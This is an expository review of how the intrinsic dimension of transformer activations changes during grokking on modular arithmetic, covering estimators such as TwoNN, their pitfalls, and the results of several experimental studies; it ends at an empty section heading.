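# Intrinsic dimension of activations during grokking and other abrupt transitions in neural network training

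## What grokking, phase transitions and intrinsic dimension are

Grokking is a delayed form of learning in neural networks. A network first fits its training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on other examples of the same task. Much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps, it becomes nearly perfect on those other examples too. Since 2022, several groups have tracked the intrinsic dimension of such networks' activations during training, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to locate one internal state among its neighbors. On small arithmetic tasks, they have repeatedly found that this dimension falls near the time that accuracy jumps.

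Researchers disagree about whether the fall in dimension comes before, with or after the jump, and whether it helps cause the jump. Some abrupt transitions in language model training come with a rise in dimension instead.

### A table with missing entries

Most of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. With modulus p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 is 9 − 7 = 2. There are 7 × 7 = 49 such sums. Division reverses multiplication, so 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 − 7 = 3. There are 7 × 6 = 42 such divisions, because division by zero is excluded.

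An experimenter picks some fraction of the pairs at random for training and keeps the rest for validation. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2. It has to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that this is a clean test because the training and validation pairs come from the same finite table. A network that fits the training pairs but fails on the validation pairs has therefore failed to learn the rule, rather than met an unfamiliar kind of input.

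A network can fit the training pairs equally well by memorizing them or by learning modular addition. Suppose the training set for p = 7 contains 1 + 4 = 5 and 6 + 6 = 5 but not 2 + 3. A lookup table stores the two training answers but has no answer for 2 + 3, while a network that computes addition modulo 7 gets all three sums right. The two solutions therefore have the same training accuracy but different validation accuracy.

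### The grokking curve

Power, Burda and colleagues were the first to report this delay, in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters excluding embeddings. The task was division modulo 97, with half of the pairs used for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the network's weights. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The validation loss, which also penalizes confidence in wrong answers, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it improved, so anyone following the usual signs would have stopped the run too early to see the network generalize.

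A gradual transition can look sudden because researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the rise from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is only as wide as a rise from step 100 to step 1,000. On a linear scale, the later rise fills most of the plot.

The timing of the jump in validation accuracy depends strongly on the training fraction. Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects and found that, near a training fraction of 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would lengthen it by a factor of roughly five to eight. With plenty of data, the training and validation curves rise together, with no delay. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, saw the same dependence for addition modulo 197,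 where a transformer generalized around step 15,000–20,000 with 30% of the pairs and around step 35,000–45,000 with 20%. There also seems to be a minimum training fraction for generalization. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a toy model of ordinary addition on the numbers 0 to 9 and found a critical fraction near 40%, below which the training pairs usually do not determine a single consistent arrangement of the numbers.

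Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, matters about as much. It gives one reason why the network keeps changing after it fits the training pairs. Many settings of the weights give perfect training accuracy, and the shrinking pushes the network from one to another. Power and colleagues found that with weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data to generalize as with most other changes they tried. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and that their networks never grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularization (any training rule that favors simpler solutions).

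That last result seems to conflict with the original curve, which Power's group produced without weight decay, but the two set-ups differ. Nanda's group computed every update from the whole training set, whereas Power's group generally used random batches and reported that the noise from batches itself helps generalization. Explicit weight decay is therefore probably not strictly required for grokking, but it is the most reliable known way to influence it. Because weight decay affects almost everything in a grokking run, it also complicates any causal explanation.

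### Points in a space

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations. A list of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space, so running many input pairs through the network gives a cloud of points at every layer, and the cloud changes shape during training. The weights are the adjustable numbers that the layers use to transform their inputs. The embedding matrix, which comes up often in this literature, is a block of weights that gives each input symbol its starting vector. For p = 97, it has only 97 points for the number symbols, whereas the activations for all pairs give thousands.

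Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe such a cloud locally. For example, each point on a flat circle in a 128-dimensional space has 128 coordinates, but a single angle is enough to locate it on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. Linear measures such as the participation ratio and the effective rank count the directions along which the points spread out. They give 2 for this circle because it lies in a plane. For a curve that twists through many directions, they can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension.

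Nanda and colleagues took apart a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that its embedding matrix places the numbers on circles. On each circle the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/113, and the network relied on five values of k, one per circle. Later layers use standard trigonometric identities to get from the angles for a and b to the angle for a + b, and the network outputs the answer whose angles match best across all five circles. Each circle needs two directions, so the five need ten. When the researchers kept only those ten of the 512 directions in the last hidden layer, the loss fell by half. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, the network did worse than uniform guessing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes this mechanism as given and examines how ordinary training produces it.

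The solution uses ten directions, but in its ideal version the last hidden layer's output depends only on a + b. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) point out in *Symmetry without a manifold* that the intrinsic dimension still need not end at 1, because the exact solution is a finite set of symmetrically placed points with no curve connecting them. The most common estimator, TwoNN, which uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors, is undefined on such a set.

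Some researchers also apply the term "intrinsic dimension" to a network's weights, where it means the smallest number of adjustable directions needed to train the network. *Less is More* (Ruppik et al., 2025) distinguishes this quantity from the dimension of activations. The grokking experiments discussed here concern activations, with the embedding matrix as the main exception.

### Why memorizing might take more dimensions

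Liu's toy model is the simplest illustration of why a rule could flatten the cloud. The model adds the vectors for two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If training has spaced the number vectors evenly along a line, the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those for 6 and 8, which the decoder has already learned to map to 14. If the vectors are scattered at random, the sum for 5 and 9 lands somewhere new and the decoder's answer is arbitrary. Generalization in this model comes from different pairs adding up to the same point, which severely constrains where the points can be.

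A memorizing network is under no such constraint. It has to separate training pairs that have different answers, but it doesn't need to place 2 + 3 near 6 + 6. Its activations can stay spread over as many directions as they had at random initialization. Tang and colleagues interpret their measurements as showing a high-dimensional, unstructured arrangement during memorization, followed by compression.

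This is an intuition, not a proof, because a flexible enough decoder could memorize any finite table from points along a single line. Memorization therefore does not strictly require many dimensions, and a low dimension does not guarantee that a network has found the rule. For example, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) found in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* that when they regularized image classifiers too heavily, the dimension of the last layer kept falling while validation accuracy got worse.

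### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Papers on grokking routinely call the jump a phase transition, usually meaning only that a network's behavior or internal structure changes abruptly during training. This loose sense includes changes that are abrupt mostly because of how they are measured. Zhao gives the example of a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every validation example. If some wrong answer is still slightly more likely each time, accuracy stays at zero throughout the rise, then jumps once the right answer becomes the most likely one.

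In physics, "phase transition" has a stricter meaning. A magnet loses its magnetization when heated past a critical temperature. Magnetization is the order parameter, a quantity close to zero in one phase and clearly above zero in the other. The loss is gradual in a small sample, steeper in larger ones, and singular only in the limit of infinite size. A steep curve at one size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition, and the test is whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

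Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran that test on modular addition. They let p play the part of size and kept the transformer fixed. Their order parameter compares the variance of the activations along the five leading directions with the variance along all the rest, so it is large when a few directions dominate. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, and measured each one late in training, after it had settled. Three things came out:

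- The change from spread-out to concentrated activations, as the training fraction increased, got steeper with larger p.
- Curves of a statistic that physicists use to locate transitions, the Binder cumulant, crossed at about the same training fraction for different p, near 0.39.
- The variation between networks with different random starts peaked at a height that kept growing with p. A smooth crossover should level off, and the growing curve fitted clearly better, more so in a denser follow-up with primes up to 397.

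The group tested only one simple formula for the levelling-off alternative, so other kinds of smooth crossover remain possible. They also could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In a first-order transition, two distinct phases coexist at the boundary, as water and steam do. Still, this is much better evidence of a phase transition in the physical sense than a steep accuracy curve is.

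This evidence concerns the training fraction, however, not time. The boundary that sharpens is between amounts of data that end in concentrated activations and amounts that do not. The results would look the same if a network just above the boundary moved gradually into its final state over tens of thousands of steps. Similarly, the "phases" in the work of Liu and colleagues are regions on a chart of learning rates and weight decay, not stages that a single network passes through. Grokking is one region and plain memorization is another.

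### Four claims about the fall in dimension

The statement that dimension drops at grokking can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

It can simply mean that the fall and the jump happen in the same run. For this to be informative, runs that never generalize should not show the fall. Brown and colleagues first reported the association on modular division. Ruppik and colleagues found it again on addition modulo 197, where the marked fall appeared in the runs that grokked.

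It can also mean that the two happen at the same time, but reports conflict on whether they do. Tang and colleagues describe a simultaneous drop. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) finds that dimension collapses well before the jump, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) finds compression that continues for tens of thousands of steps after it. The reports may conflict partly because they measure different quantities. Tang's group estimated the local intrinsic dimension of activations, Kazanskii used their participation ratio, and Truong mainly used the effective rank of the embedding matrix. Differences in how they define "the same time" may also contribute. Validation accuracy can take many thousands of steps to rise, so a fall in dimension can coincide with the start of the jump and still come long before its end.

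The fall may reflect a reorganization inside the network, in which a rule replaces a lookup table, but that is a further claim. An estimate of dimension is one number computed from a cloud of points, and it could drop for other reasons. For example, the rule might already be in place, and weight decay might only be removing what remains of the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues give some support to this possibility, since in their network the mechanism for addition formed well before validation accuracy jumped, and the memorized answers were removed around the time of the jump.

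The strongest claim is that the fall in dimension helps cause generalization. Even perfectly matched timing could not establish this, because weight decay or something else might drive both. Testing the claim requires changing the dimension directly and checking whether generalization happens earlier or later. Kazanskii did this by penalizing variance outside a chosen number of directions, and in some settings grokking came up to 52 times sooner. But the penalty is also a new form of regularization, which was already known to speed up grokking, so the speed-up alone does not show that the lower dimension was responsible.

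## How intrinsic dimension is estimated and how the estimate can mislead

All four claims depend on measuring the dimension of a cloud of activations. Researchers can't observe that dimension directly, so they estimate it from the distances between points, most often with TwoNN. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for data such as images and molecular simulations. Its short derivation also shows where the method can go wrong.

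### From two distances to a dimension

For a point in the cloud, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbor and r₂ the distance to its second-nearest. TwoNN uses only the ratio m = r₂/r₁, which is at least 1.

Suppose the points fall at random, with roughly constant density out to the second neighbor. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂ around the chosen point. The ratio m exceeds some value x exactly when the nearest neighbor lies inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/x. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the smaller ball fills a fraction x^(−d) of the larger one. That fraction is the probability that m exceeds x, and the probability that the ratio is at most m is therefore

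F(m) = 1 − m^(−d).

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbor is more than twice as far away as its nearest neighbor in half of cases. On a plane this happens in a quarter of cases, and in ten dimensions in about one in a thousand. In high dimensions, the two distances are therefore usually almost equal. The formula does not include the density, so the density can vary across the cloud as long as it is nearly constant within each small neighborhood.

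Two methods are commonly used to get d from N ratios. Facco and colleagues rearrange the formula into −log(1 − F(m)) = d log m, which is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They sort the ratios, assign the i-th smallest the value F = i/N, plot the points and fit the line. They leave the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit because a few extreme values can ruin it. On a heavy-tailed dataset of dimension 20, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

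The other way is maximum likelihood, which picks the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Under the formula for F, log m has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the estimate is one over the average of log m:

d = N / sum(log m).

For example, suppose five points have ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0. The natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.639, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.639, or about 3.05. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, show that replacing N with N − 1 removes an upward bias. This lowers the estimate here to 2.44 but makes little difference with thousands of points. Their formula for a 95% confidence interval gives roughly 1.0 to 6.3 for these five ratios. With 3,000 independent ratios, the standard error would be under 2% of the estimate.

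The line fit drops the largest of the same five ratios, because log(1 − F) is infinite there, and gives 3.66. The two methods agree on large, well-behaved samples, but unusual ratios affect them differently. Brown and colleagues used the line fit in their grokking experiments. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) used maximum likelihood.

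### Local estimates

A single TwoNN estimate for a whole point cloud averages over regions that may have different dimensions. *Less is More* therefore uses a local version, which runs TwoNN on the L nearest neighbors of each point and averages the results over all points. It uses L = 64 for modular addition and L = 128 for language data.

A larger L gives steadier local estimates but takes in more curvature and more variation in density. An estimate from 64 ratios has a standard error of about one-eighth of its value. Averaging over thousands of points reduces this random error but not any systematic error. A small neighborhood also has an edge problem. In a ten-dimensional ball, only about 0.1% of the volume lies within half the radius of the center, so nearly all of the 64 points lie close to the boundary. If the calculation measures distances only within the neighborhood, it leaves out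 the neighbors that many of these points have just outside the boundary.

The estimate also depends on the averaging method. If each of the five ratios above gives a separate estimate, 1/log m, the ordinary mean of these estimates is 4.74 instead of 3.05. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) tested this on shapes of known dimension. For two related estimators that also use neighbor distances, ordinary means were very inaccurate in very small neighborhoods, and harmonic means were much better. With 64 points per neighborhood, this problem should be small.

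### Participation ratio and effective rank

The linear measures ignore neighbors and use the overall spread of the cloud. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective rank starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a matrix. Divide each one by their sum to get shares q₁, q₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is then

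exp(−q₁ log q₁ − q₂ log q₂ − …).

If n directions are equally strong and the rest have zero strength, both measures equal n. When the strengths differ, both are lower than the number of directions in use, and the participation ratio is usually the lower of the two because it uses squared quantities.

For a Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio determines the relative spread of the squared distances between random points. Each squared distance is a sum of independent terms, one for each direction, weighted by the variances. The participation ratio is the number of directions of equal variance that would produce the same relative spread. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies TwoNN to such a cloud and defines a new dimension measure by matching moments in a similar way. If the cloud doesn't fill its directions as a Gaussian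 does, linear measures such as the participation ratio and nonlinear ones such as TwoNN can disagree widely. Lee and colleagues found a nonlinear dimension of around ten and a linear dimension of around a thousand in the same language models.

### An idealized solution to modular addition

The circular solution that Nanda and colleagues found is a useful test case because every measure can be calculated by hand. The calculation below uses an ideal version of that solution, not measurements of a trained network.

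Each number a from 0 to p − 1 can be represented by a point with ten coordinates, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for five different frequencies k between 1 and (p − 1)/2. If a could vary continuously, the point would trace a closed curve, so the underlying dimension is 1. Over the p actual numbers, each coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated. The ten eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are therefore equal, and the participation ratio is (10 × 1/2)² / (10 × 1/4) = 10.

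For TwoNN, we need distances. The squared distance between the points for a and a + δ is

4 × the sum over k of sin²(πkδ/p).

This distance doesn't depend on a, and it is the same for δ and −δ. If shifting by δ gives a number's nearest neighbor, shifting by −δ gives another point at the same distance. So r₁ = r₂, m = 1 and log m = 0 for every number, and the maximum-likelihood formula divides by zero.

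Small imperfections in the arrangement would break the ties, but the estimate would still be wrong. If the two distances differed by 1%, log m would be about 0.01 and the estimate about 100, even though the points lie on a one-dimensional curve. The estimate would rise without limit as the imperfections shrank. The points also don't follow the curve closely. With p = 113 and k = 50, going from a to a + 1 turns the angle by 159 degrees, so the nearest points in space are generally not the nearest along the curve.

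The linear measures always give an answer here, but they depend on how strong each frequency is. Suppose one frequency has four times the variance of each of the others:

| Measure | Five equal frequencies | One frequency with four times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the underlying curve | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 6.4 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 9.5 |
| TwoNN | undefined (log m = 0) | undefined (log m = 0) |

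Strengthening one circle could therefore lower a network's participation ratio from 10 to 6.4 without changing the rule or the number of circles.

### Near-duplicates and clusters

Exact ties push the TwoNN estimate up, but near-duplicates push it down. Modular addition is an obvious source of near-duplicates, because a network that has learned that order doesn't matter may give a + b and b + a almost the same activation. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that a modular addition dataset has p(p + 1)/2 examples if the two orders count as one, and p² if they count separately. For p = 97, that is 4,753 or 9,409 examples. In the larger dataset, nearly every example also appears in the other order. If half of the examples are chosen at random for training, about half of those will have their reordered version in the training set too.

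Suppose each point's twin is ten times closer to it than its next neighbor is. Then m = 10, log m = 2.3, and the estimate is 0.43. If the twin is a hundred times closer, the estimate is 0.22. These values reflect only how close the twins are, not the dimension of the cloud.

Even a few twins can greatly lower the estimate. In a cloud of dimension 10, log m averages 0.1. If a tenth of the points are given a twin ten times closer than the next neighbor, the average rises to 0.32 and the maximum-likelihood estimate falls to 3.1. Leaving the top 10% of ratios out of a line fit removes exactly these points, but they still affect the ranking of the others, and the estimate is about 6.5.

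This can't explain every reported fall. Brown and colleagues used modular division, where a/b and b/a usually have different answers, so swapping the numbers produces no twins. *Less is More* uses addition, but it estimates dimension from a sample of at most 3,000 activations. With p = 197 and 30% of the pairs in the training set, there are about 23,700 distinct activations, so an activation at the equals sign has about a 4% chance of having its twin in the sample. *Less is More* also removes exact duplicates before sampling, but not near-duplicates.

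With p = 97, each answer belongs to 97 pairs, and a network that has learned addition may pull their activations close together into a cluster. If a cluster contains many sampled points, both nearest neighbors of a point usually lie in the same cluster. Shrinking the cluster reduces r₁ and r₂ by the same factor, so their ratio m stays the same. TwoNN then measures the dimension of the scatter within each cluster. Tighter clusters do not by themselves lower this estimate, so it could stay high even if the network generalized perfectly.

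A smaller sample changes the result. With two points per answer, each point's nearest neighbor is inside its cluster and its second-nearest is outside, so the points behave like twins and the estimate drops sharply. With one point per answer, TwoNN measures how the answers are arranged. The same network can give three very different estimates, depending on how many activations the researcher samples. The example from *Less is More* would have seven or eight sampled equals-sign activations per answer, enough for scatter within clusters to affect the estimate strongly if the clusters are tight.

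### Sample size and scale

Adding data brings neighbors closer together, so it changes the scale of the measurement as well as its accuracy. For example, a hundred random points on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide are about 0.01 apart, so they look like points on a line and TwoNN gives roughly 1. With 100,000 points, the typical spacing is smaller than the width, and TwoNN gives roughly 2.

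Facco and colleagues demonstrated this on a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it climbed as they added points and the noise became visible. To address this, they repeat the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes where it stays constant. For images of handwritten 2s, the estimate stayed at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images, while the full set of 1,032 gave an overestimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a one-dimensional spiral, added noise to all three coordinates, and got a TwoNN estimate of 2.99. They developed versions of TwoNN that use more distant neighbors. These versions are less sensitive to noise but need the density to stay constant over a larger region.

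The dependence on scale suggests another explanation for a fall in estimated dimension during grokking. Suppose a network's activations already lie near a low-dimensional surface, with some scatter in many other directions. If weight decay slowly shrinks that scatter, the TwoNN estimate stays high while the scatter is larger than the spacing between neighbors, then falls once it is smaller. Even a steady decline in scatter could therefore produce a fairly abrupt drop in the estimate, although no new structure formed at that moment.

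Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators do well on low-dimensional shapes but are less accurate above about six dimensions, where they usually underestimate. TwoNN's estimates also varied relatively widely from sample to sample. Hadfield reports that TwoNN underestimates known dimensions on synthetic data, but Binnie and colleagues often saw overestimates on sets of rotation matrices. Most of the estimates that Brown and colleagues report for grokking networks are above six, so these errors are hard to rule out.

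### A finite table of inputs

A finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. As Binnie and colleagues point out, one can always draw a curve through all the points, which would make the dimension 1. The distribution that the points came from can have an intrinsic dimension, and the usual argument for an estimator is that its estimates approach that true value as the sample grows.

With modular arithmetic, the sample can't keep growing, because p = 97 gives only 9,409 pairs and no further pairs lie between them. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, so the activations for 3 and 4 need not be close together. TwoNN can't establish that the network uses a smooth surface, even if we can imagine one through the activations, as with the circles above.

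Macocco, Glielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics*, designed an estimator for discrete data on a lattice, such as DNA sequences, where distances can't become arbitrarily small. Around each point, they count the data points within a smaller and a larger radius. If the density is locally constant, the ratio of the two average counts should match the ratio of lattice sites within those radii, which depends on the dimension, so they solve for the dimension that fits. On random points in two- and six-dimensional lattices, their method was accurate at all scales, while two older methods were not. For a real collection of DNA sequences, it estimated a dimension of about 2. The method also includes a check that compares the whole distribution of counts with the model's prediction.

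This method doesn't transfer directly to grokking. The inputs are discrete, but the activations are vectors of real numbers and don't lie on a known lattice. If we apply the method to the pairs (a, b) themselves, we get the dimension of the table, which is 2 at every training step. For tables of yes-or-no features, *What is the intrinsic dimension of your binary data?* (2024) uses a different definition that doesn't require choosing a distance between data points. That quantity isn't a local count of coordinates, so it wouldn't determine how to interpret a TwoNN estimate either.

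The habit of checking the fit does carry over. In *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution*, applying TwoNN directly to a sequence distance with a maximum value of 1 gave a curved plot that no straight line could fit. The researchers traced the problem to this maximum and restricted the calculation to smaller neighborhoods. Ties and near-duplicates should also show up on this plot, because many ties make the points start above the origin and near-duplicates add a tail of very large ratios on the right.

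### Which token positions go into the cloud

A transformer computes an activation at every position in its input. The input "a ∘ b =", where ∘ is the operation symbol, has four positions. Lee and colleagues use only the activation at the last position, because in the models they study it is the only position with access to the whole input. *Less is More* uses activations from all four positions.

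In the small transformer of *Less is More*, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The activations for a and for the operation symbol therefore depend on a alone, so for p = 197 each of these positions has at most 197 distinct activations. Nearly all the other distinct activations are split equally between b and the equals sign. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, so if the training loss covers only the answer, as in the set-up of Notsawo and colleagues, no prediction uses the last-layer activations at b. Training would then never directly correct about half of the distinct activations. If the dimension at the equals sign fell from 16 to 8 while the dimension at b stayed at 16, the average would fall only to about 12.

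### Do changes matter more than absolute values?

In image classifiers, estimated dimension often rises through the early layers and then falls toward the output. The true dimension shouldn't rise, because each layer computes its activations entirely from those of the layer before, and a smooth function can't raise the dimension of a set. Brown and colleagues attribute the rise to estimator error, but argue that the measure is still useful because they need only consistent trends and comparisons. *Less is More* defends its local estimates in a similar way. It acknowledges that TwoNN is accurate only under strong assumptions, but treats this as secondary because the researchers care about changes in the estimates.

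The strip example gives a more specific explanation than estimator error. If a layer stretches the strip's width a thousandfold, the estimate rises from 1 to 2, even though the strip was always two-dimensional. On this view, TwoNN roughly counts the directions in which the cloud extends further than the spacing between neighbors. Both layers and training can raise or lower that count.

An estimate of intrinsic dimension can exceed the number of factors that produce the data. Brown and colleagues describe intrinsic dimension as "the minimal number of factors of variation" in a network's representation, but every activation at the equals sign is a function of just two numbers, a and b. Estimates of eight or more therefore can't be counts of those factors. They more likely reflect how irregularly the network scatters its 9,400 or so inputs. If so, a fall in the estimate means that the scatter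 has become more regular or smaller at the scale of neighboring points, not that the network has dropped variables it used before.

Relying on changes in the estimate avoids some of these problems. If TwoNN always returned 80% of the true dimension, a fall in dimension would still appear at the right time. Keeping the sample size, neighborhood size and token positions fixed removes other differences between training steps. If the estimator underestimates high dimensions more severely, a fall would look smaller than it is, but the bias wouldn't create one.

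The defense is much weaker against errors that change during training. Twins move together when the network learns that order doesn't matter, clusters tighten when it learns which pairs share an answer, and leftover scatter shrinks under weight decay. All of these could happen around the time of grokking, which is when researchers want to interpret the estimate. A change in the estimate would then reflect a real change in the cloud, but any of these could have caused it.

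Agreement between estimators helps only if they have different weaknesses. Lee and colleagues chose TwoNN partly because it correlates strongly with other estimators, and they confirmed this with another estimator that also uses neighbor distances, but near-duplicates can distort both. The participation ratio is a better cross-check because it doesn't depend on which points are neighbors, although a single dominant frequency can lower it. Researchers could also keep only one order of each pair, analyze the equals sign separately, and repeat the estimate with several sample sizes. If the estimate still fell after these checks, near-duplicates and sampling would be unlikely causes, but shrinking scatter could still explain it.

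## Intrinsic dimension of activations recorded during grokking

Four groups have estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations throughout grokking runs. All four trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on addition or division modulo a prime, and used estimators that rely on each point's two nearest neighbors. In each experiment, the activations of networks that generalized had a lower dimension late in training than earlier.

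| Study | Task | Weight decay | Networks | Activations measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Division modulo 97 | Varied | 16 | Both layers, validation and training pairs |
| *Less is More* | Addition modulo 197 | 0.01 | 35 | Last layer, training pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, 149 and 197 | 0.1 | 45 | Last layer, validation pairs |
| Notsawo and colleagues | Addition modulo 97 | 1 | 2 to 5 per training fraction | Every layer, validation and training pairs |

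### Sixteen networks on modular division

Brown and colleagues trained 16 networks for 40,000 steps each, varying weight decay and training fraction. They tracked the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations on the validation pairs. In the networks that grokked, it dropped suddenly at about the time validation accuracy rose. The intrinsic dimension of activations after the first layer followed a similar pattern.

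The lowest dimension that each network reached averaged 8.53 for the networks that grokked and 16.16 for those whose validation accuracy was still low at the end of training. At a dimension of 8.53, a point's second-nearest neighbor is typically about 12% farther away than its nearest neighbor, compared with about 6% at 16.16.

A run's lowest value doesn't show when the low point came, so the timing evidence comes from the individual curves. Random fluctuations also pull the lowest value below the typical level, and the two averages don't show how far the groups overlap. With 16 different networks, it is hard to tell the effect of the settings from chance variation.

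In some of those curves, the dimension spiked before it dropped. This happened when there was little training data and grokking came late, as in the network trained on 15% of the data with a weight decay of 0.01. The spike came as validation accuracy began to rise, and the dimension then fell below its earlier plateau. Brown and colleagues suggest that such a network is escaping from a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, but they did not test this.

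Intrinsic dimension may also rise because the rule forms before the memorized answers are gone, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. The activations would then reflect both for a while, and adding two unrelated patterns can spread points along more directions than either pattern would alone. Whichever explanation is right, the intrinsic dimension in these runs rose before any fall.

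### A rise before the fall

*Less is More* kept weight decay fixed and varied only the training fraction, using seven values from 10% to 50% with five random seeds for each. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.) It tracked the mean local intrinsic dimension of the training pairs for 60,000 steps.

Across all of these runs, the dimension typically rose during the first few thousand steps. With training fractions of 20% or more, it then fell substantially as validation accuracy began to climb. With fractions of 10% and 15%, the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise, and validation accuracy stayed low.

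Averaging over seeds can hide a lag between accuracy and dimension. If five networks each change abruptly but at different steps, their average curves change gradually, so accuracy and dimension can seem to change together even if one lags the other by a thousand steps in every network. The group therefore also plotted each network separately. The timing of grokking varied greatly between seeds, and in the individual networks too, the drop in dimension coincided with the increase in validation accuracy.

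Tang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on validation pairs for three primes and three training fractions, with five seeds per combination. For p = 197, the mean local dimension climbed to about 20–25 during memorization, dropped sharply as the networks grokked, and settled near 5. A point's second-nearest neighbor was typically 4–5% farther away than its nearest at the peak, and about 22% farther away at the end.

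The early rise matters for interpreting the later fall because memorization helped raise the intrinsic dimension from which the fall starts. The flat curves at 10% and 15% fit this account, since those networks memorized their training pairs and their intrinsic dimension then stayed at the level it had reached during memorization.

Notsawo and colleagues had already described a similar trajectory in a 2023 appendix. They estimated the dimension at every layer for training fractions from 35% to 90%. The dimension grew at the very beginning of training, then decreased with strong oscillations, then stabilized. They used the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN, whose estimates had a 99.6% correlation with those from the line fit.

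The curves in the appendix have the same overall shape as those in the other studies, but they are weaker evidence that the fall is specific to grokking. The researchers describe the curves without giving typical values and do not compare them with networks that failed to generalize. They also link the dimension, mainly in the last layer, to oscillations in training and validation performance, not specifically to the jump.

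These oscillations suggest that accuracy and dimension could also change together because of a shared cause. The networks went through "slingshots", brief instabilities in which the training loss rises sharply and the weights change abruptly. The change in the weights could shift both accuracy and dimension. When Notsawo and colleagues limited the size of the weight updates, the loss spikes shrank and the networks still generalized, but later. Large spikes are therefore not necessary for grokking, at least in their set-up.

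In the same work, validation accuracy on modular addition rose early in training to about the same percentage as the training fraction, stayed there, and only much later rose to nearly 100%. The plateau is probably due to near-duplicates, validation pairs that also appear in the training set in reverse order. With a training fraction of 40%, about 40% of the validation pairs have their reversed version in the training set, and a network that treats a + b and b + a alike will get those right without knowing the rule.

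If so, these networks learned that order doesn't matter long before they grokked. Near-duplicates that formed that early could lower the dimension estimate, but they wouldn't make it fall at the jump. This makes near-duplicates a less likely explanation for the fall, but doesn't rule them out, because the activations for a + b and b + a could still have moved closer together later.

### Which activations change

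The fall also occurs on inputs that the network could already answer. *Less is More* measured only training pairs, which the networks had answered almost perfectly since early in training. Brown and colleagues measured both training and validation pairs and found the same trends in each. The arrangement of the activations for training pairs therefore changed during grokking, even though the network's answers to those pairs barely changed. This fits the idea that the network replaces its memorized answers with a rule. It would be harder to explain if the network had kept those answers and learned to handle only the new pairs.

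The fall also extends beyond the activations that produce the answer. Tang and colleagues gave their transformer only two tokens, a and b, and estimated the dimension from the pooled last-layer activations at both positions. Only the second position's activation produces the answer, so training never directly corrects the first position's activation.

Even so, the activations at the first position must have compressed too. They make up about half of the cloud, so if their local dimension had stayed at 20, the mean over all points could not have fallen below 10, but it fell to about 5. The activations at both positions probably changed because the layers apply the same weights at both.

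The low values are hard to compare between studies because the last-layer dimension of 8.5 on division and the mean local dimension of 5 on addition come from different tasks, samples and neighborhood sizes. Changes within a network are more reliable than absolute values, so the fall of about three-quarters or more in the experiment by Tang and colleagues is more informative than the final value.

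### What "predict" means

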